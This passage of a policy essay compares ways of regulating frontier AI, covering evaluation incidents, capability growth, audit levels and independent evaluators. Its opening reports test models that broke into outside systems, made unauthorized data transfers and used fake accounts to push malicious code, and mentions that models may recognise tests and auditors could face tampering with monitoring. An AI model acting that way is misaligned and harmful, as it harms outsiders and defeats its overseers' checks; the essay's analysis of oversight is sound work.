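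The underlying hazard was not entirely new, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two problems with the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. But it seems not to have connected these problems to the test itself, where a model with those tendencies, no safeguards and a route to the internet could harm outsiders.

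A certificate for the released product would probably have missed both incidents, because it would describe a model with its safeguards on. A safety case for release could have had the same gap. Rules that apply only from release don't cover the period before it, when a developer knows least about its new model.

Detection also differed greatly. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic did not discover until August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. An assessor who used the company's incident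 count in the spring would have had too low a figure.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in both organizations' follow-up tests. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognized the test. A certifier with a fixed pass mark would have to pass the newer models either way, but a risk assessor could reasonably keep the tighter controls until there was evidence from real use.

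### How fast the evidence goes out of date

The time between reviews matters more as models improve faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate for METR that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would double ten times in three years, growing about 1,000-fold.

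A technical standard can realistically take three years to develop. The European Commission asked for standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and Europe's standards bodies had not finished them by August 2026. The table compares the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon with METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled about every seven months.

| Time between reviews | Example | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
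|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their most frequent | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | Anthropic's risk reports, at their least frequent | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | Illinois's audits, from 2028 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 3 years | A slow technical standard | 1,024-fold | 35-fold |

The 1,024-fold figure is an extrapolation and will be too high if progress slows. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, so ten more doublings would mean tasks that take a skilled person about 14 working years. METR also cautions that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and a longer horizon does not necessarily mean greater risk. Even at the older rate, a standard would apply to models with horizons 35 times as long as those that existed when it was written.

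A developer can revise a risk assessment in weeks, while a legislature or standards committee may need years to change a rule. This difference in speed is the best argument for risk management when models are new in kind. But it applies only to the parts of an assessment that the developer can revise quickly. The randomized trial of novices in a biology laboratory took months, and replacing an outdated trial with a guess would weaken the evidence behind the assessment.

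### Expiry dates, triggers, margins and halts

An expiry date is the easiest remedy to write into a rule. A certificate that lapses after six months limits gradual drift but does nothing about a sudden change the week after the test. Renewal also requires a current test, because repeating a saturated benchmark every six months would only make an outdated result look recent.

Triggers tie retesting to the change itself. AISI's work on computing budgets suggests one that regulators could easily overlook, which is an increase in the computing power agents can use on each task. A developer that allows ten times as much may change what its agents can do without retraining them. More obvious triggers are internet access and permission to run unattended. Incidents are much less reliable triggers because someone has to notice them. A rule requiring retesting after any unauthorized access would have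 applied to Anthropic's January incident about seven months late.

A developer using a safety margin acts before its model reaches the dangerous level. Suppose a regulator considers a time horizon of 100 hours dangerous and evaluators test every six months. At METR's recent rate, the horizon could grow 3.2-fold between tests, so the developer should act at about 32 hours. If the measurement were as uncertain as METR's was for Opus 4.5, the developer would have to allow for a further factor of 2.3 and act at about 14 hours. Public models have already passed that point, so a margin that accounts for both growth and uncertainty can require action now. Developers will therefore be tempted to choose a smaller margin.

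Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the people instead of the model. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of research and asks the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, that work stops until they can. This requirement should become outdated more slowly than a benchmark, because auditors can ask for an explanation of any system. But staff would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands, so the audit would be better at exposing careless engineering than new kinds of model behaviour.

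Halting is the remedy that depends least on understanding what has changed. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, without waiting until it could explain or correct the models' behaviour, and published its analysis of that behaviour only in late October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, which included tighter internet controls and monitoring during each run. AISI (2026) later wrote that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

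AISI could stop its own tests without losing customers. A company that halts a release may lose a great deal, so a halt is more credible when someone outside the company can order it. That person also needs clear grounds for ordering one, such as an agent acting on a real system without permission. The possibility that a model is more capable than its tests suggest is too broad a reason, because it applies to nearly every new model, and a regulator that always stopped for it would approve almost none.

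### Which failures are easier to see

Failures of the compliance-based approach are easier to see when both the requirement and the measurement are public. Once Anthropic disclosed its training compute, anyone could see that it was below the 10²⁶ threshold. Before then, the failure was almost invisible, because a model below the threshold produces no breach, report or failed test. A regulator could make such failures much easier to see by requiring large developers to report the compute and main test results of every model, including those below the threshold.

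Risk-management failures are harder for outsiders to detect than compliance failures. When a company publishes each version of its policy, outsiders can at least see that a commitment has been removed, as they could with Anthropic's. They usually can't see that a confidential assessment omits a hazard, or that no comparable cases support an estimate of "low". The bank regulators' exclusion is unusual because it makes the limits of their guidance public. An AI developer's risk assessment could do the same by listing the estimates that have no past cases behind them, though a developer seeking permission to release a model has an incentive to keep that list short.

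## How can the two be combined, and who judges each part?

Under most current rules, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders check whether it kept its own promises. Several proposals would keep the outside checks but have someone else decide how much risk is acceptable. They differ on who should decide and how soon anyone can write detailed rules.

### Principles first, rules later

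Schuett and colleagues would begin with a broad legal duty, such as keeping the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. Developers would choose how to meet it. Regulators would judge whether they had met it, using safety cases, powers to investigate and perhaps staff based permanently in developers' offices. As good practice became clearer, regulators would turn it into rules.

For the imagined biology model, the law might at first require only that the model not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer could choose a mix of training, filters and identity checks, and defend that choice to the regulator. If experience showed that one kind of identity check worked well, the regulator could then require it.

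Some duties could be specific from the start, such as requiring developers to report particular facts about each model. Schuett and colleagues would leave others general for now, such as the duty to screen training data. They think a detailed screening rule could be useless or even harmful, because nobody fully understands which data are dangerous.

This plan rests on seven assumptions, and events since 2024 have supported some better than others.

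| Assumption | Evidence since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Strong support: AI agents broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 |
| Many safety practices are still immature | Strong support: the first joint guidance from public AI institutes came out in July 2026 and omits attacks on safeguards |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Mixed: they have the models and the money, but METR devised the time-horizon measure and AISI a safety-case template |
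| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Support: Anthropic dropped a commitment because of its rivals, and OpenAI's framework allows similar changes |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Mixed: AISI has expert testers, but they depend on companies for access |
| Regulators can assess a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested: EU officials gained enforcement powers only in August 2026 |
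| Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably true of the largest, but their customers also bear the cost |

The assumption about assessing practices matters most because the early years of the plan depend on it. Assessing a safety case may well be easier than writing a rule that suits every model, but the assessor still has to know how much risk is acceptable. British ministers, for example, have yet to define this.

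Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about incentives could support either approach. A company that wants to cut corners can exploit a vague principle, but it can also follow the letter of a precise rule while ignoring its purpose. They propose close oversight to address this. The American state laws give developers much of the freedom in this plan but little of the oversight, so poor results under those laws would not show that the plan had failed.

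American nuclear regulators went in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by in-house experts and later modifying them in light of a more principle-based approach. Schuett and colleagues would consider starting with rules for AI if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could innovate equally well, or if legal certainty were a priority. The first condition arguably holds for some security controls on model weights, but not for preventing deception.

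In September 2026, US senators were discussing a pact close to the first stage of this plan. It would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

### Is the developer following its framework, and is the framework good enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that called California's law inadequate, published its own plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August 2026. The plan would have each large developer publish a safety framework covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for the frameworks and update them regularly.

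Examiners would then check whether the developer follows its framework (what ARI calls compliance assurance) and whether the framework meets the federal standards (adequacy assurance).

The framework in the earlier example commits the developer to only 200 test questions about biological weapons. If the federal standard required 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a developer that asked all 200 and got no harmful answers would pass the compliance check but fail the adequacy check, which would require about 3,000 answers, none of them harmful.

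Both checks compare something with a requirement fixed in advance, so both are largely compliance-based. The regulator has already judged how much risk is acceptable by choosing the 0.1%. ARI's plan therefore moves that judgement from the company to the government, but does not make it easier. Adequacy findings would also help the regulator decide what the next standards should require, which is why ARI would never let private firms make them.

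The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would instead have very large developers hire licensed private verifiers to assess whether their safeguards achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Private verifiers might hire experts faster than a government could. But unless the government defined "acceptable", firms paid by developers would decide how much risk the public should bear.

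ARI would let private verifiers help with compliance checks, in three phases:

1. The government examines every developer itself, because no healthy market of verifiers exists yet.
2. In each risk area, the government and one accredited verifier both examine the developer, which chooses the verifier.
3. Two accredited verifiers examine the developer in each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

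Each area would move to the next phase only when the regulator certified that enough verifiers could do the work. Cyberattack testing could reach the third phase while testing for loss of control was still in the first. The government would keep doing some examinations in every area so its staff stayed skilled enough to check the verifiers' work. If two examiners reached markedly different results, the regulator would review the difference.

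ARI also wants an emergency power for dangers not foreseen in the standards. A few named senior officials could recall a model or halt its training, internal use or release. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

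This power works better against a model that is already attacking hospitals than against one that officials only suspect is dangerous. With a new kind of model, there may be no substantial evidence until harm has begun. ARI partly addresses this problem with another rule: if there is a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until it is resolved. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which gives it a good reason to produce evidence quickly.

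Anthropic has favoured a more specific trigger. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft in which the government could block models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds limit officials' discretion over severity, but someone still has to decide how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people means ten expected deaths, and courts could reasonably disagree about whether such a model "threatens" more than 50.

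### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal that circulated in Washington that November, would give the government more of the work. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as American officials already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

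This is a simple way to combine the two approaches. Officials make one risk judgement for each level, and examiners then check compliance. A developer would know what it had to do and could not lower its own standards when a rival moved ahead.

Assigning a model to a level is difficult because a developer has to discover what its model can do, and may underestimate it, whereas a laboratory knows which pathogen it plans to handle. Matching safeguards to levels in advance is also hard, which is partly why Anthropic dropped a similar structure from its policy.

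Under the proposal, the agencies would publish the levels within six months. Europe's standards bodies had not finished their work on the AI Act after more than three years. Six months may be enough to produce a rough scale with a few obvious safeguards, such as strict security for any model that can help build a biological weapon, but it is unlikely to be enough to develop validated tests that place every model on the scale.

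### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that private firms write the detailed requirements. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) identifies two problems with current rules: companies and industry bodies decide how much risk is acceptable, with little democratic control, and governments don't know enough to specify what companies should do.

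In a "regulatory market", the government sets the required outcome. One of Hadfield's examples is that a model must not make a terrorist group more likely to build a biological weapon than it would be using existing methods without AI. Several licensed private regulators devise their own tests and requirements to achieve that outcome. Each developer must sign up with one of them and follow its requirements. The government checks whether the private regulators achieve the outcome and can take away their licences if they do not.

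Comparing against non-AI methods keeps earlier models out of the baseline. Competition between private regulators should attract investment in better tests, because a regulator that finds a cheap way to detect dangerous behaviour can use it to win developers as customers.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, but Hadfield replies that a regulator that failed to achieve the outcome would lose its licence and therefore its whole market. She also argues that private regulators with their own revenue may be harder to mislead than public ones with tight budgets. Her first argument works well where officials can measure the outcome. For example, if the outcome is a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, the government can count accidents and revoke the licences of regulators whose customers' cars crash too often.

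A biological attack might happen only once in decades, so officials could license a very lenient private regulator for years without seeing a failure. They would have to judge the regulator's tests directly, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. Hadfield accepts that the approach depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the private regulators, but expects that to be easier than regulating AI developers.

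The proposals divide the work as follows.

| Proposal | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who writes the detailed requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | Lawmakers set a principle, and regulators apply it | Developers at first, then increasingly regulators | Regulators, with help from third parties |
| ARI | A federal regulator, through minimum standards | Developers, in frameworks that meet those standards | Government examiners, and later private verifiers for compliance |
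| Hazard levels | Federal agencies | The same agencies | Federal examiners inside the companies |
| Regulatory markets | The government | Competing private regulators | The private regulators, under government supervision |

### How much an audit can establish

All four designs depend on what the checkers can see. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

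| Level | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off, for weeks or a few months | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs, computing records, safety cases and staff interviews, for months | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
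| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision, for years | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks on hardware and records, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything outside the model under test. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own evaluations and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers use. This auditor still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so an AAL-2 audit might not catch a fraud like that of the breast-implant maker PIP.

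Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. They suggest that AAL-4 might eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

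### Evaluators inside the companies

Leading developers gave outsiders much more access in late 2026. Anthropic's October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that six METR staff have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

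In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

This is a real improvement on testing a model through a public interface. But even a narrow right to redact can have a large effect, as when Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's October review. Delays are also more harmful when models improve quickly, because a report may describe a model that the company has already replaced.

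Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their powers, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. The arrangements are also voluntary, so the public has no right to this scrutiny if a company ends it.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

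An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence on auditors' independence. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and could choose and pay them directly. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

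For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated some of the auditors' measurements, a step called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

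The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. Back-checks are probably a strong deterrent, because an auditor does not know which results inspectors will check. If inspectors repeat a random 20% of an auditor's tests, an auditor who falsifies ten results has an 89% chance that they will check at least one of the ten.

Current arrangements for AI mostly lack these features. Anthropic and OpenAI chose their embedded evaluators. Developers will choose and pay their own auditors under Illinois law, and companies also hire the outside auditors under the White House accord. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still hope for repeat business. No current arrangement seems to include routine back-checks by another team.

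ARI's plan has versions of all three. Developers' fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs, the government would eventually assign one of the two verifiers, and government staff would inspect the verifiers' work. ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from any one developer.

The lesson from Gujarat applies more directly to compliance than to adequacy. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, and a second AI evaluator can rerun a test or count how many conversations a filter screened. But if two experts disagree about whether a safety case is strong enough, no measurement can settle the disagreement. This is a good reason to separate the two tasks, as ARI does. Independent firms can check compliance, while a public body takes responsibility for judging adequacy.

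Random assignment would also be less effective in AI, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model. If there were four qualified evaluators and five developers, each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developers again. A regulator would have to pay to train more evaluators before random assignment made much difference.

### Would two layers of checks cost too much?

A developer that has to satisfy both a detailed standard and a broader judgement about its framework could do much of the work twice. In ARI's third phase, two verifiers would examine each developer in five areas, making ten examinations. If each cost $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit, a round would cost $10 million. ARI's plan applies to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. For the smallest of them, a round would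 cost up to 10% of annual training spending, compared with 0.2% for a company that spends $5 billion.

Cost is therefore a minor objection for the largest companies. Expert time is scarcer than money, and two teams examining the same model could take up all the time of the few people who understand it. Sharing test results would help, as long as each team could also run its own tests. ARI would reduce duplication with state laws by letting compliance with federal rules satisfy any state requirement that covers the same conduct and is no stricter.

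### Would early rules lock in weak practice?

CSIS found existing company practices mirrored in state laws. If a federal law made those practices the national standard, companies would have little legal reason to improve on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the related problem that one federal proposal's main requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

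ARI proposes a minimum standard that can only rise. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of every developer in the next cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but not the safety margin behind it.

Under a rising standard, a developer that invents an expensive safeguard may keep it secret, because revealing it could make it compulsory. The incentive to hide it is weaker if rivals would have to adopt it too, since the inventor would then lose less by going first. A mistaken rule could also be hard to remove if nobody could prove that dropping it was safe. The regulator could reduce this problem by letting developers propose a substitute and show that it works at least as well, as American pipeline operators could under their first mandatory security rules.

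The lack of tests is a better argument for introducing regulation in a careful order than for delaying it. A regulator could begin with rules that anyone can check now, such as reporting duties and tests of whether filters are running, and use general principles for hazards like deception. Schuett and colleagues recommend something close to this, but it will work only if somebody also funds the missing tests.

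### Could officials misuse their discretion?

A regulator with broad discretion can respond to new dangers, but its officials can also favour some companies or punish others. There are already grounds for concern in the United States. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes how the government caused two of the country's most capable models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

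Supporters of binding rules reply that officials already have this discretion, and that a statute would limit it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for mandatory independent audits and enforceable standards set by the government. If an official treated a company unfairly, the company could cite the published standards and a court could apply them. The hazard-level proposal would also confine examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions.

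Capture by industry happens more slowly. Examiners who spend years inside a company may come to share its views or hope to work there. ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict moves between examiners and developers. These rules would help, but would also make it harder to recruit people who could earn much more at an AI company.

Court review of emergency orders protects companies better than it protects the public. A developer can challenge an order that unfairly stops its model, but if officials decline to stop a favoured company's dangerous model, there is no order for a court to review. Requiring officials to publish and explain every adequacy decision, including decisions to accept a framework, would make such favouritism easier to detect.
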